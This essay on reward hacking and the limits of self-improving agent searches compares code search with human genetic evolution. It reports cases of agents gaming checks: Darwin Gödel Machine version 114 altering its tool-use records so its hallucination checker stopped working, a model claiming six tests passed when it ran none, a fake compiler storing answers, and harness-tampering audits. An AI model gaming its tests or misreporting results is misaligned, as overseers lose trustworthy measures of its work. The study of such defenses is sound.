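Reward hacking doesn't require a language model, or any understanding of the test. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects cases from researchers who evolved programs and simulated creatures. In one case, researchers used GenProg, which repairs software by genetic programming, to fix a faulty sorting program. The tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg evolved a version that always returned an empty list, which the tests accepted because nothing in it was out of order.

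Lehman and colleagues explain that a loophole is often easier to find than the intended solution. A real repair may need several edits that help only when combined, while a single edit may be enough to make the program return an empty list.

Charles Ofria, one of the researchers behind the Avida experiments, wanted to study how digital organisms cope with harmful mutations, so he tried to block any mutation that made them reproduce faster. His system tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it reproduced faster than its parent. Reproduction rates stayed level at first, then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop reproducing when they received them.

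Ofria then varied the inputs to match normal conditions. The organisms evolved to perform reproduction-boosting tasks only some of the time, so some still passed the test. He finally solved the problem by tracking reproduction rates along each lineage and deleting any organism that reproduced faster than its ancestors.

Language models can find more elaborate loopholes. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a user of AlphaEvolve says the system created a new type of list and changed the meaning of its length. A critique step checked each experiment for common loopholes before the search began, but reward hacks still often appeared. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve also exploited tests that only approximated a mathematical condition. For example, if a function must be positive everywhere but the test checks only certain points, it can pass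 and still be negative between them.

### The hallucination experiment

Zhang and colleagues encountered reward hacking when they used the Darwin Gödel Machine to reduce a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the model had a very long text to read, it sometimes wrote a request to use a tool and made up the result instead of using the tool. In one log, it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none.

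Each agent in the experiment attempted three SWE-bench tasks. On each task, it earned one point if it invented no results, and a second if it also used real tools every time it called the model. Its score was the average over the three tasks, so the maximum was 2. The program that checked for invented results relied on records that the agent's own code made whenever a tool ran.

The search ran for 150 iterations and produced two notable agents. Version 96 scored 1.67 and reduced the problem. Its ancestors had improved the records of tool use and then tried several remedies, such as deleting invented results from the model's text. Version 114 scored a perfect 2 after only two edits, but it had not solved the problem. It had changed its record-keeping in a way that stopped the checker from working, despite an instruction not to.

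A comment in the code describes the change as a switch to a more structured format. The model may have been trying to cheat or tidying up without regard for the instruction. A search that selects by score will favor the edit either way.

The agents couldn't see the checker's code while they edited themselves. Zhang and colleagues found that hacking was more frequent when the code was visible, but they give no rates. Hiding the code didn't prevent the hack in version 114 because the checker still depended on records that the agent could change.

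### Visible tests and held-out tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how far passing tests can differ from building working software. Its 30 tasks range from a program that reads a common data format (about 1,500 lines) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000 lines). Agents get a written specification and visible tests, which mostly check one feature at a time. Held-out tests check whether the same features work together. In a database task, for example, the visible tests might check joining two tables and grouping the results separately, while a held-out test requires both at once.

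The benchmark's main measure is

*reward hacking gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed*

All the leading agents came close to passing every visible test, but the gaps varied widely. These four programs had gaps for very different reasons:

| Program | Visible tests | Held-out tests | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine C compiler from an AIDE search | 53% | 43% | 10 |
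| Fake compiler from the same search | 97% | 0% | 97 |
| Database with features that don't work together | 100% | 35% | 65 |
| C compiler built under human supervision | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 |

A compiler translates source code into a form that a computer can run. The fake one only returned stored answers to the visible tests. The search had already produced the genuine compiler, but AIDE chooses programs by their scores on those tests, so it selected the fake one.

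Such deliberate exploits were rare. Most of the gap came from programs like the database, whose parts worked alone but not together. The supervised compiler, which its developers built with a different set of tests, failed mainly because it accepted invalid programs. A program can therefore have a large gap just because it is unfinished, so "reward hacking" is a harsh name for much of what the benchmark measures. But selecting by visible tests doesn't separate unfinished programs from finished ones either.

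Larger tasks allowed more hidden failures. The gap at the 90th percentile, which only a tenth of runs exceeded, grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of a reference solution. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those over 25,000. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation, though.

Stronger models had smaller gaps in SpecBench, but in the Vesper experiment only the stronger model hacked its score. These results seem to conflict because the two experiments mostly counted different things. Vesper's reviewer looked for programs that exploited the scoring, which may take skill to write, while most of SpecBench's gap came from incomplete work, which stronger models produce less often.

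Longer searches did not reliably close the gap. In an earlier study included with SpecBench, Zhao and colleagues had agents speed up GPU kernels, small programs that perform one part of a neural network's calculations on a graphics chip. The agents saw how fast each kernel ran by itself, and the researchers tested whether it also made training a whole model faster. The share of tasks with a faster kernel was 26.4 percentage points higher than the share with faster training after 10 steps, and 57.8 points higher after 100.

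Some of those kernels may really have been faster. If a kernel accounts for 1% of training time, doubling its speed cuts total training time by only 0.5%, which normal variation in timing can hide.

### A search that reduced reward hacking

Selection doesn't always make reward hacking worse. Srikanth and colleagues, from the same company as the SpecBench researchers, gave a similar kernel test to agents from AIDE² that had evolved without any kernel tasks. They tested 38 combinations of a kernel and a model to train, such as the language model GPT-2. The agents saw only how fast the kernel ran by itself. The researchers counted a case as reward hacking if the kernel ran more than 2% faster by itself but either lost over half of that gain during training or crashed.

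| Agent | Cases of reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Starting agent | 55% |
| Version 47 | 39% |
| Version 85 | 32% |
| Human-built agent | 39% |

With 38 combinations, the fall from 55% to 32% means about nine fewer cases. That is roughly twice the standard error if the combinations are independent, but many share a model, so the evidence is weaker than that suggests. Version 85 and the human-built agent differ by only about three cases, which could easily be chance. The rate also needs to be read alongside the real gains in speed, because an agent that sped up no kernels would have a rate of zero.

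If the fall is real, hidden grading is a likely cause. AIDE²'s outer loop graded agents on private data, so exploiting quirks of the public score helped an agent only if it also raised the private grade. The grading didn't select directly for honest kernels, but it favored agents whose solutions worked beyond the visible test, and that tendency could carry over to how they write kernels.

One of version 85's edits fits this explanation. It added a reminder to every code-writing prompt that private data would determine the score and that the model should prefer solutions that generalize. Srikanth and colleagues did not test which edits reduced the hacking. Repeating the search on the same tasks with public grading would show whether hidden grading was responsible.

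### What the defenses leave open

Hidden tests keep an agent from storing the answers, but selection still favors whatever raises the test score, including exploiting mistakes in the tests. Held-out tasks avoid this until developers use the results to choose between agents. Iacob and colleagues instead let the evaluator evolve along with the agents, which helps only if their trusted examples expose these exploits.

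Making the visible tests more thorough has mixed results. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap on one database task fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap on the C compiler task grew by 25 points.

When the agent and the selector use separate scores, as in AIDE², an agent isn't rewarded for fooling its own score. But the agent that rewrites the code in AIDE² can read the private grades of earlier versions. Over a long search, it could learn to make edits that help on the private tasks and on little else.

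An evaluator outside the editable code prevents an agent from rewriting its own grade, provided that the agent can't alter the evidence either. In the hallucination experiment, a separate program could have recorded each use of a tool. AIDE² may not have been fully isolated from its evaluator either. Version 85 included a patch for a private scoring script that marked every test case as failed whenever one of them failed. The patch was a sensible repair, but it suggests that the agent's code could affect its own grading. Even a protected evaluator would not have stopped the fake compiler, which passed the visible tests without altering them.

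Asking agents to look for reward hacking in their own work is unreliable. In the earlier kernel study, two versions of this request reduced the rate of reward hacking from 78.5% to about 60%, while two others did not help. On programming contests, one version raised the rate from 44.1% to 64.8%.

Other people can review the edits stored in a search's archive. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) used a language model to check published searches for edits that broke a rule of honest testing or record-keeping, whether or not they raised the score. The model flagged at least one edit in 63.1% of the Darwin Gödel Machine's iterations and 73.6% of those in *Hyperagents*. Some flagged edits from the first ten iterations remained in the best agents at the end.

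These percentages probably overstate the problem. In a test with planted edits, the same model caught 74.9% of the bad ones but also flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. At that rate, an iteration with ten harmless edits would have a 48% chance of at least one false alarm. The harmless planted edits imitated tampering, so ordinary edits may cause fewer false alarms. GPT-5.6 Sol, the auditor that caught the most bad edits, still missed 13% of them and flagged 9.3% of the harmless ones.

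Vesper's reviewer checks a program before it can have children. If a bad edit enters the lineage at iteration 5 and an auditor doesn't find it until iteration 80, most of the archive may have inherited it, and the search will have used misleading scores to choose parents for 75 iterations.

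## How far can new code take an agent whose model stays the same?

Suppose a travel-planning agent finishes 60% of its plans, and the finished ones score 0.5 out of 1 on average. An unfinished plan scores 0, so the agent's overall score is 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.30. A better harness might stop the agent from getting stuck, so that it finishes every plan. But if the plans are no better, the score can't rise above 0.50. To go further, the harness has to help the model write better plans, or the model has to change.

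Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, measured both parts of this score while a search rewrote the harness around a small frozen model, Qwen3.5-4B. The score rose from 0.156 to 0.292. The share of plans the agent finished rose from 59% to 88%, and the average quality of finished plans rose from 0.27 to 0.33. That rise in quality came mostly from a change in which tasks the agent finished. On tasks the model could finish with or without the evolved harness, its plans improved by only 0.01 to 0.02.

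The share of attempts that went in circles or ran out of steps fell from 64% to 37%. The share that ran smoothly but produced a poor plan rose from 10% to 28%, because many of the agents that no longer got stuck wrote bad plans.

A larger model, Qwen3.5-9B, already finished 97% of its plans before the search. The search raised the plans' average quality from 0.31 to 0.39, helped by a file of lessons from earlier attempts, so a harness can also improve the content of a model's work. But among attempts that ran smoothly, the share that produced poor plans stayed at about 25%.

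Tian and colleagues then trained a small set of extra weights for the 9B model on its own best attempts. In the original harness, such failures on held-out tasks fell from 28% to 5%, and the trained model scored 0.45, about the same as the untrained model in the evolved harness. The model could therefore still learn from training, although the attempts used for training came from the evolved harness.

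The search, rather than the model, may cause part of this ceiling. The model that proposed the edits never received a summary of which requirements the plans failed to meet. Tian and colleagues added this information in a search with another model but found no clear gain.

### When the harness is the problem

A single fault in a harness can hide much of a model's ability. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026) started with a 49-line harness that passed the full output of every command to the model. On BrowseComp-Plus, which requires searching a large collection of documents, a broad search could print tens of millions of characters, more than GPT-5.6 Sol could read, and the attempt crashed.

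The model later rewrote its harness to shorten long outputs while working on other benchmarks. With the new harness, it solved 57 of the 65 BrowseComp-Plus tasks that had crashed under the old one, and its score on that benchmark rose from 34% to 90%. The average gain on four other benchmarks that the search had not used was only 1.6 points, which could be chance.

Three of the four models that Xu tested improved their scores by rewriting their own harnesses. Crashes nearly disappeared, but the share of wrong answers stayed about the same or rose. Still, one model, GLM-5.3, made over half of its gain on tasks it had previously answered wrongly, so better code did more than prevent crashes.

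A harness can even replace the model. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a search on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. The harness for a tiny model grew from 66 lines to 503 and solved every task used in the search without calling the model. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, had written this harness, which contained fixed recipes for jobs such as heating food and a table of where 47 kinds of object are usually found.

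The frozen model therefore limits the agent only on the work that the code leaves to the model. But writing that code takes knowledge, which came from a stronger model in the ALFWorld search. An agent that rewrites itself has to get that knowledge from its own model, from test results or from outside sources.

### Where the extra points come from

Ding and colleagues tried to separate new ability from two other ways to raise a score. An evolved harness may use more compute, for example by asking the model five times and taking a vote. It may also exploit quirks of the benchmark. They measured each part of the gain by changing one thing at a time:

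- *extra compute = original harness with the evolved one's compute − original harness*
- *overfitting = evolved harness − evolved harness with its shortcuts removed*
- *remainder = total gain − extra compute − overfitting*

On a test of creative association, one search raised Opus 4.8's score by 6.9 points. Giving the original harness the same amount of compute raised it by 5.1 points, so better design accounted for the other 1.8.

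Across 21 combinations of model, benchmark and search method with clear gains, overfitting accounted for an average of 54% of the gain and extra compute for 14%. That leaves at most about a third for improvements that might work elsewhere. However, 13 of the 21 combinations used ALFWorld or LiveMath, which both have easy shortcuts. In 21 of the 35 LiveMath questions used for the search, the correct answer was that another option is true but a stronger result can be proved. All three search methods found this pattern. One evolved agent later correctly answered all 53 test questions that followed the pattern, but only 22 of the other 71.

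Shortcuts mattered much less on SWE-bench Verified, where Ding and colleagues found overfitting in only one of the five searches with clear gains. But two of the other four produced agents that did worse than the original on held-out tasks, so a gain without an obvious shortcut may still not carry over to new tasks. Two more searches, one of them with Opus 4.8, found no improvement.

### Do the gains shrink as models improve?

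In *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran harness searches on SWE-bench Verified with six models. They changed only the skills, which are short advice documents that an agent could consult.

| Model | Starting score | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6% | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7% | 19.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2% | 15.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0% | 2.4 |
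| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2% | 2.6 |

Each gain is the best of three searches, so luck inflates the gains somewhat. The strongest and weakest models both gained little. A model has to be good enough to use a better harness. On another benchmark, Qwen3-32B opened a skill in only 25% of its attempts and followed the advice in 14% of those, compared with 96% and 76% for Opus 4.6.

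Even a modest model may gain little from new code if its starting score is already high. *HarnessX* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-9B gained 44 points on ALFWorld but only 1.1 on a customer-service benchmark where it started at 93.5%.

The clearest recent results come from *RRSI* (Regularized Recursive Self-Improvement), by Xia, Han and colleagues at Google Cloud and three universities (2026). Their search keeps one current harness instead of an archive. A candidate can combine up to four edits early in a coding search but only one by the end, which makes it easier to tell which edit helped. A model reads each candidate first and rejects any that refers to particular test tasks. The search also rejects candidates that score too far below the best so far or use more tokens than their gain justifies.

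Xia and colleagues ran the search separately with Claude Opus 4.8 and the weaker Gemini 3.5 Flash. They chose edits using only Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks, then tested the final harnesses on SWE-bench Verified.

| Model | Benchmark | Before | After | Fall in failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 74.2% | 80.2% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 64.6% | 78.7% | 40% |
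| Claude Opus 4.8 | SWE-bench Verified | 82.0% | 83.8% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | SWE-bench Verified | 76.8% | 79.0% | 9% |

The last column divides the gain by the share of tasks the agent initially failed. The weaker model improved more on the tasks used for selection, but on the held-out benchmark, failures fell by about a tenth for both models. The held-out gain for Opus 4.8 was small but probably real. Its 95% interval ran from 1.1 to 4.0 points, and a second search with the same model reached 83.4%.

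The Darwin Gödel Machine's 30-point gain in 2025 isn't directly comparable with Xia and colleagues' 1.8-point gain. An agent that starts at 82% can't gain 30 points, and the tasks it still fails are probably harder than the ones it already solves. Some may be impossible to solve fairly. The faulty tasks that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified make up about 16% of the benchmark, so an agent at 83.8% may have few sound tasks left to solve. Xia and colleagues also began with a harness that people had already developed, while the Darwin Gödel Machine began with a deliberately basic one. Its 30-point gain was measured on tasks that the search had used to choose agents.

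The 2025 gain amounts to 38% fewer failed tasks, close to the 40% reduction for Gemini 3.5 Flash on Terminal-Bench. This comparison is also rough, because it treats every failed task as equally hard to fix.

Giving the same evolved harness to two models is a fairer test. *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models* (2026) describes a harness evolved with a weaker Qwen model, whose success rate rose from 29.2% to 78.0%. The same harness raised the success rate of a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 84.4% to 93.6%. The stronger model gained far fewer percentage points, but its failures fell by 59%, compared with 69% for the weaker model. With the evolved harness, the weaker model still succeeded less often than the stronger one had with the original harness.

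A harness developed with one model doesn't always work well with another, though. When Xia and colleagues gave a much weaker Gemini model the harness evolved with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the weaker model's Terminal-Bench score rose only from 11.2% to 14.6%. In *Reinforcement Building* (2026), a harness built for one model lowered another's success rate on security tasks by 12.2 points. A developer who switches to a new model may therefore have to repeat part of the search.

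Stronger models may also be better at rewriting their own code. In Xu's experiment, GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol each gained about 5 points on average across five benchmarks. The weaker GLM-5.3-Flash gained 1.9, which could be chance, and GPT-5.6 Luna lost 9.2. Luna had written code that deleted old messages when a conversation grew long, including users' requests. Its attempts then took longer because it was missing information. Luna wrongly treated this as pointless repetition and cut the history it kept further, from 480,000 characters to 48,000.

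By contrast, Lin and colleagues found that edits by the small Qwen3.5-9B helped other agents about as much as edits by Opus 4.6. The results may differ because of what the models could change. An agent can ignore a bad advice document, but Luna's deletion code affected every long conversation, and Xu's system accepted any new version that could run.

### What self-revision can't do in theory

None of these experiments shows where the ultimate limit lies. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) proves that one exists, but it is very far away.

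A yes-or-no problem is computable if some program always stops with the right answer. The halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop, is not computable. Lu considers an agent with access to a fixed source of information, A. The agent may rewrite any part of itself, including its improver, as long as a program with access to A could carry out each change. Lu proves that if the agent always stops with the right answer to a problem, an ordinary program with access to A can also solve that problem by simulating the agent step by step, including all its changes. Self-revision alone therefore can't solve the halting problem.

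The theorem assumes exact answers for every possible input and counts any new information from a person, a website or another model as an addition to A. It sets no limit on time or memory, so it doesn't show how fast, cheap or accurate an agent can become. Even a simple agent that can write and run programs could in this sense solve any computable problem, although it may never find the right program. Lu gives the example of an agent that stores more and more answers in a table, which lets it answer more questions quickly without solving any problem that was previously uncomputable.

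Another of Lu's theorems concerns when an agent that learns a rule from a teacher can safely stop asking questions. Suppose the teacher uses a parity rule on three switches, A, B and C. The agent asks about three combinations:

| Switches on | Teacher's answer | "An odd number of A and B are on" | "C is on" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | No | No | No |
| A and C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B and C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
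| A only | Not asked | Yes | No |

Both rules fit all three answers. The third question added no information, because the first two answers already determined the third. Asking about A alone would have identified the rule. Lu proves that the agent can be certain only when its questions cover every independent direction in which the possible rules can differ. Lu also proves that no general procedure can work out a sufficient set of questions from arbitrary programs.

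The theorem requires a known family of rules and a teacher that never makes a mistake, and a software benchmark provides neither. But the theorem still shows why passing many similar tests may reveal little about how an agent will do on a different task.

### Evolving the code that trains models

The model limits how far new code can take an agent, but a search can raise that limit by changing how the next model is trained. Novikov and colleagues reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had found a faster way to divide up a matrix multiplication used to train Google's Gemini models. The routine ran 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by only 1%.

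The overall saving is small because the routine is only one part of training. A routine that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time, so this one must have accounted for roughly 5% of the total. Halving the training time would take 69 successive cuts of 1%. AlphaEvolve also wrote a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity, and it simplified a circuit for a later Google AI chip.

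These changes took relatively little computation to test because the new code had to do the same job as the old code. A computer can check that a faster routine gives the same answer without training a model. Changing a network's architecture, training data or learning rule affects what the network learns, and the only sure way to find out whether it learns better is to train it.

*Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (2018), by Real, Aggarwal and colleagues at Google, describes a search that randomly changed the operations and connections inside image-recognition networks and trained each new network from scratch. The search tested about 20,000 networks in about a week on 450 graphics processors, which is roughly 3,150 processor-days, or just under four processor-hours per network.

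Each test took little compute because the networks were small and learned to classify tiny pictures. The researchers then built a larger version of the winner, which did very well on a much harder set of images, so in that case the small test was a good guide to performance at a larger scale.

It won't always be. Suppose design A makes fewer errors than design B in a small training run, but B benefits more from extra compute. With every tenfold increase, A's error falls by 10% and B's by 15%:

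| Training compute | Error of design A | Error of design B |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 4.00 | 4.30 |
| 10× | 3.60 | 3.66 |
| 100× | 3.24 | 3.11 |
| 10,000× | 2.62 | 2.24 |

A search that tests designs at either of the two smaller sizes will choose A, even though B is much better at full size. Repeating the small test would only add evidence for the wrong choice. Testing the finalists at several sizes would show that B is catching up, but each larger test costs about ten times as much as the last. If a small run cost $1,000, testing 80 designs would cost $80,000, or $8 million at 100 times the size.

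doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026) describes a way to change a network without starting again for each idea. An AI agent examines a network during training, looks for something that it is failing to learn, and writes several small programs that might help. It ranks these using measurements from inside the network and adds the best one as a new layer. Ordinary training then continues and adjusts how much the network relies on that layer. The ranking replaces many of the separate training runs that would otherwise be needed.

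In one experiment, a network learned to carry out classical algorithms on inputs of certain sizes but did poorly on sizes in between, even after twice as much training. Adding code layers during training raised its accuracy on the in-between sizes from 33% to 79%. Code suits classical algorithms especially well because a short, exact program can follow the same rule for an input of any size, but many of the patterns that language models learn can't be written as short, exact programs.

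doubleAI also let DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash act as the agent on itself. With a code layer that reads the model's internal state, its accuracy on two mathematics contests rose from 64% to 71%. Such contests contain only a few dozen questions each, so this is a much smaller body of evidence than a large benchmark would provide. The company presents all of these as early results.

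## How does selecting code differ from the evolution of human beings?

The searches for better agents described so far ran for days or weeks, and most produced no more than a few hundred copies. The human lineage has evolved separately from the chimpanzee lineage for about six million years. Both processes copy, vary and select, so human evolution also has a population size, a mutation rate and a number of generations, all of which geneticists have estimated.

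### Six million years of births

*Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025) compares nearly complete genomes of six ape species with the human genome and dates the split between humans and chimpanzees at 5.5 to 6.3 million years ago. If a generation lasted 25 years on average, that is 220,000 to 250,000 generations. An average of 20 or 30 years would change the figure by about a fifth. The calculations below use 240,000 generations.

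In genetics, a population's effective size is the size of an idealized, randomly mating population that would lose genetic variety to chance at the same rate. It is usually far smaller than the number of living individuals. Yoo and colleagues estimate an effective size of 198,000 for the common ancestors of humans and chimpanzees. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) use about 10,000 for humans in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*.

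In *Human de novo mutation rates from a four-generation pedigree reference*, Porubsky, Dashnow and colleagues (2025) counted new mutations by comparing the DNA of parents and children in a family of 28. They estimate that a child has between 98 and 206 mutations that neither parent had. About 75 of these change a single letter of DNA, and most of the others change the length of a repetitive stretch. Fathers contribute at least three quarters of the total. This is only one family, but *Large, three-generation human families reveal post-zygotic mosaicism and variability in germline mutation* reports a similar figure of about 70 single-letter changes per child across 33 families.

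This search has covered single changes thoroughly. Even at a low estimate of 10,000 births per generation, there would have been 2.4 billion births since the split. The human genome has about 9 billion possible single-letter changes, so each would have occurred about 19 times on average. But the chance that two particular changes ever arose as new mutations in the same birth is about one in 6.5 million. As in the earlier example of two edits that help only together, the first change usually has to survive by itself until the second one arrives.

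Where the human and chimpanzee genomes line up, 1.37% of the letters differ outside the sex chromosomes, according to *Evolutionary dynamics of pseudoautosomal region 1 in humans and great apes*. That is about 40 million letters. But Yoo and colleagues found that 12.5% to 27.3% of an ape genome has no simple one-to-one match in another species, partly because repetitive DNA changes quickly and partly because it is hard to align.

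Most of the 40 million differences probably have little or no effect. A harmless mutation can spread through a whole population by luck. The expected number of new mutations in each generation that will eventually do so equals the average number of new mutations in one copy of the genome. This is about 37 single-letter changes, half the total in each child, who has two copies. Over 240,000 generations, luck alone would have changed about 9 million letters in the human lineage and a similar number in the chimpanzee lineage. Many of the other differences probably already existed within the large ancestral population. The number of differences is therefore a very poor measure of how much selection achieved.

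### Which changes affected the brain?

The human brain weighs about three and a half times as much as a chimpanzee's, although human bodies are only about 20% heavier, according to Scientific American's *Genes Expressed in Brain Evolving at a Medium Pace*. The article reports that Chung-I Wu of the University of Chicago and colleagues found that the evolution of genes active in the human brain had slowed. Wu suspects that the brain's complexity makes its genes harder to change.

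Yoo and colleagues identified 3,268 regions of DNA that changed unusually fast in the human lineage. Their method can't distinguish selection from a high mutation rate as the cause. Some of the regions are in *ADCYAP1*, a gene that is less active in certain neurons of the human motor cortex than in the same neurons of macaques. The gene is similarly less active in neurons that songbirds need for singing. The similarity suggests a connection with speech, but it doesn't show that the changed DNA helps people to talk.

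Researchers have demonstrated an effect on the brain for very few of the differences. Yoo and colleagues mention three human-specific examples linked to the frontal cortex, *SRGAP2C*, *ARHGAP11* and *NOTCH2NL*, and say that hundreds of other candidates still need extensive experiments.

Researchers have tested the human-specific gene *ARHGAP11B*, which began as a partial copy of an older gene after the human and chimpanzee lineages split. In 2015, researchers in Dresden put it into the brains of mouse embryos. The embryos produced more of the cells that divide to make neurons, and in some the normally smooth outer layer of the brain began to fold. In 2020, a German and Japanese team added the gene to marmosets, which are small monkeys, and the fetuses developed a larger and more folded outer layer. The experiment ended before birth, so it could not show whether the monkeys would have been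 more intelligent.

The copied gene has this effect only because one of its letters later changed, which altered the end of the protein it makes. The copy probably made little difference at first and could easily have disappeared before that happened.

### How fast can selection work?

Selection requires some individuals to leave fewer descendants than others, and a species can survive only a limited amount of this. In 1957, the British biologist J. B. S. Haldane calculated how many extra deaths it takes to replace one version of a gene with a better one throughout a population. The total is usually about 30 times the number of individuals in a generation. The strength of selection hardly affects this total, because a bigger advantage causes more deaths per generation but completes the replacement sooner.

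If the extra deaths amount to a tenth of each generation, one replacement takes 300 generations, the average Haldane suggested. At that rate, the human lineage has had time for only 800 replacements since the split.

Haldane's total may be much too high. Kimura and Crow, in *Natural selection and gene substitution*, report the mathematician William Feller's objection that Haldane had neglected how the population changes in response. A single death can also remove bad versions of many genes at once, so the deaths needed for separate replacements don't have to add up.

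In 1961, the Japanese geneticist Motoo Kimura expressed the speed of selection in bits in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If a variant has a 1 in 1,024 chance of taking over a population by luck, and selection makes its success certain, selection has added 10 bits. Kimura showed that the rate of gain is proportional to the fitness a population loses while one variant replaces another. His standard value for that loss, 0.199, gives about 0.29 bits per generation. He estimated that animals had gained around 100 million bits in the 500 million years since the Cambrian period began.

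Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, defends a limit he first derived in 1995:

*bits gained per generation < log₂(offspring per pair / 2)*

If a pair has 16 children and two survive to replace their parents, selection has picked one child in eight, which gives at most 3 bits of information. With six children per pair, the limit is 1.6 bits. Worden counts information in an organism's traits instead of its DNA. For example, a species gains one bit if the spread of its body weights narrows from 10 kilograms either side of the average to 5 kilograms.

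This total covers all the traits of a species, so Worden expects less than one bit per generation for the brain. At that rate, the human brain would have gained less than 10 kilobytes of new design in the past two million years, or about 80,000 generations. He concludes that this is very small compared with the design inherited from earlier mammals.

### Why sex changes the limit

Suppose one person is born with a mutation that protects against a disease, and another with a mutation that improves digestion. Because people reproduce sexually, a child can inherit both. If people reproduced asexually, nobody could have both unless the second mutation happened again among the first person's descendants. The two lineages would compete, and one of the useful mutations would be likely to die out with its carriers. *The speed of evolution in large asexual populations* (2009) explains that this limits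 how fast fitness can rise.

The physicist David MacKay used a simple model to calculate how much difference sexual reproduction makes. Each position in a genome is either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. With 10,000 positions set at random, the average individual has 5,000 good ones, with a standard deviation of 50. If only the fitter half of the population breeds, the parents average about 5,040. Sex then shuffles their genes, so the children vary almost as much as the previous generation did, and the next round of selection gains about 40 more. Without sex, selection soon uses up the variation. The population then has to wait for new mutations, and its gain falls to about one good position per generation.

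With sexual reproduction, the information gained per generation in the model grows with the square root of the number of positions in the genome. For a genome with 100 million positions, the gain is on the order of 10,000 bits.

Worden argues that the effects of genes multiply, and calls the model irrelevant to real species because it adds them up instead. A cell gets energy from a chain of chemical reactions, for example, and the whole chain fails if one enzyme doesn't work.

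MacKay's model still works when the effects of genes multiply. If every bad version of a gene cuts the chance of survival by 1%, the individuals with the fewest bad versions are still the fittest, so selection picks the same parents. The model fails when one change is useless or harmful without another. It therefore describes how selection adjusts existing traits, such as height, better than it describes how selection builds a new organ.

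Hledík and colleagues have since proved a more general limit:

*bits gained per generation ≤ k × population size × cost of selection*

Here *k* is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 for sexual reproduction if selection acts on both parents. The cost measures how much fitness varies within the population. If half the population has 50% more children than the other half, the cost is about 0.03 bits. With *k* = 2 and a population of 10,000, the limit is then about 600 bits per generation.

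The earlier limits were much lower because they assumed strong selection. If only the carriers of one variant may breed, selection settles that variant's fate in one generation but leaves no selection for other genes in that generation. Weak selection on many genes shifts the odds slightly for each one, and the shifts add up. In a simulation of 40 individuals with 1,000 genes, selection maintained 0.088 bits per gene but 88 bits in total.

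| Calculation | Bits per generation | Total over 240,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Kimura's estimate | 0.29 | 9 kilobytes |
| Worden's limit, with six children per pair | 1.6 | 48 kilobytes |
| Hledík and colleagues' limit, in the example above | 600 | 18 megabytes |
| MacKay's model, with 100 million positions | about 10,000 | Every position is good long before the end |

These calculations give a remarkably wide range of results, although they don't all measure the same kind of information. Hledík and colleagues doubt that evolution has come close to their limit, because some selection is strong and wasteful, and changing conditions can reverse earlier gains. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the human genome can hold only about 25 megabytes of meaningful information, but computer simulations didn't support his argument, according to a summary on the discussion site LessWrong.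 The mathematics therefore doesn't settle how much of the human brain's design is new.

Most searches over code have nothing like sex, although the Mendel Gödel Machine and the group-evolution methods come close.

### The two processes side by side

The right-hand column uses the Darwin Gödel Machine's run on SWE-bench where a number is needed.

| | Human evolution | Search over an agent's code |
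|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Random mutations, and sex, which reshuffles existing variants | Edits by a language model, usually aimed at a particular fault |
| Number of offspring | A few per pair, of whom about two survive to breed in a stable population | As many as the budget allows (80 in total) |
| Generation time | About 25 years | About four hours for each child |
| What is selected | Anything that leads to more surviving descendants | A high score on tasks that people chose |
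| Who pays for testing | The organisms, by dying early or having fewer children | The developers, in money (about $22,000) |
| Are learned improvements inherited? | Not through genes, but people can teach them | Yes, if the agent writes them into its code or notes |
| Can discarded ancestors return? | Generally not | Yes, if the archive has kept them |

The first row is Harris's contrast between random and directed change. The last row has partial exceptions in nature. Worden imagines moles in which a single gene has switched off the development of eyes while the instructions for making them remain in the DNA. A later species could regain eyes within a few generations. The exception is only partial because unused instructions slowly collect mutations, while an archived program doesn't change.

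Natural selection also tests far more than a coding benchmark, which covers only its own tasks. A mutation that improves digestion but causes deafness affects survival in both ways, and the number of descendants reflects the overall result. However, natural selection favors intelligence only when it helps an animal leave more descendants. If a larger brain uses more extra food than it helps to find, selection favors a smaller brain.

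### What a failure reveals

When a child dies of malaria, the death does not direct future mutations toward genes that affect red blood cells, which the parasite attacks. The parents' next child still gets about 75 random single-letter changes in its DNA. If a protective variant happens to arise, it can spread only because its carriers leave more children on average.

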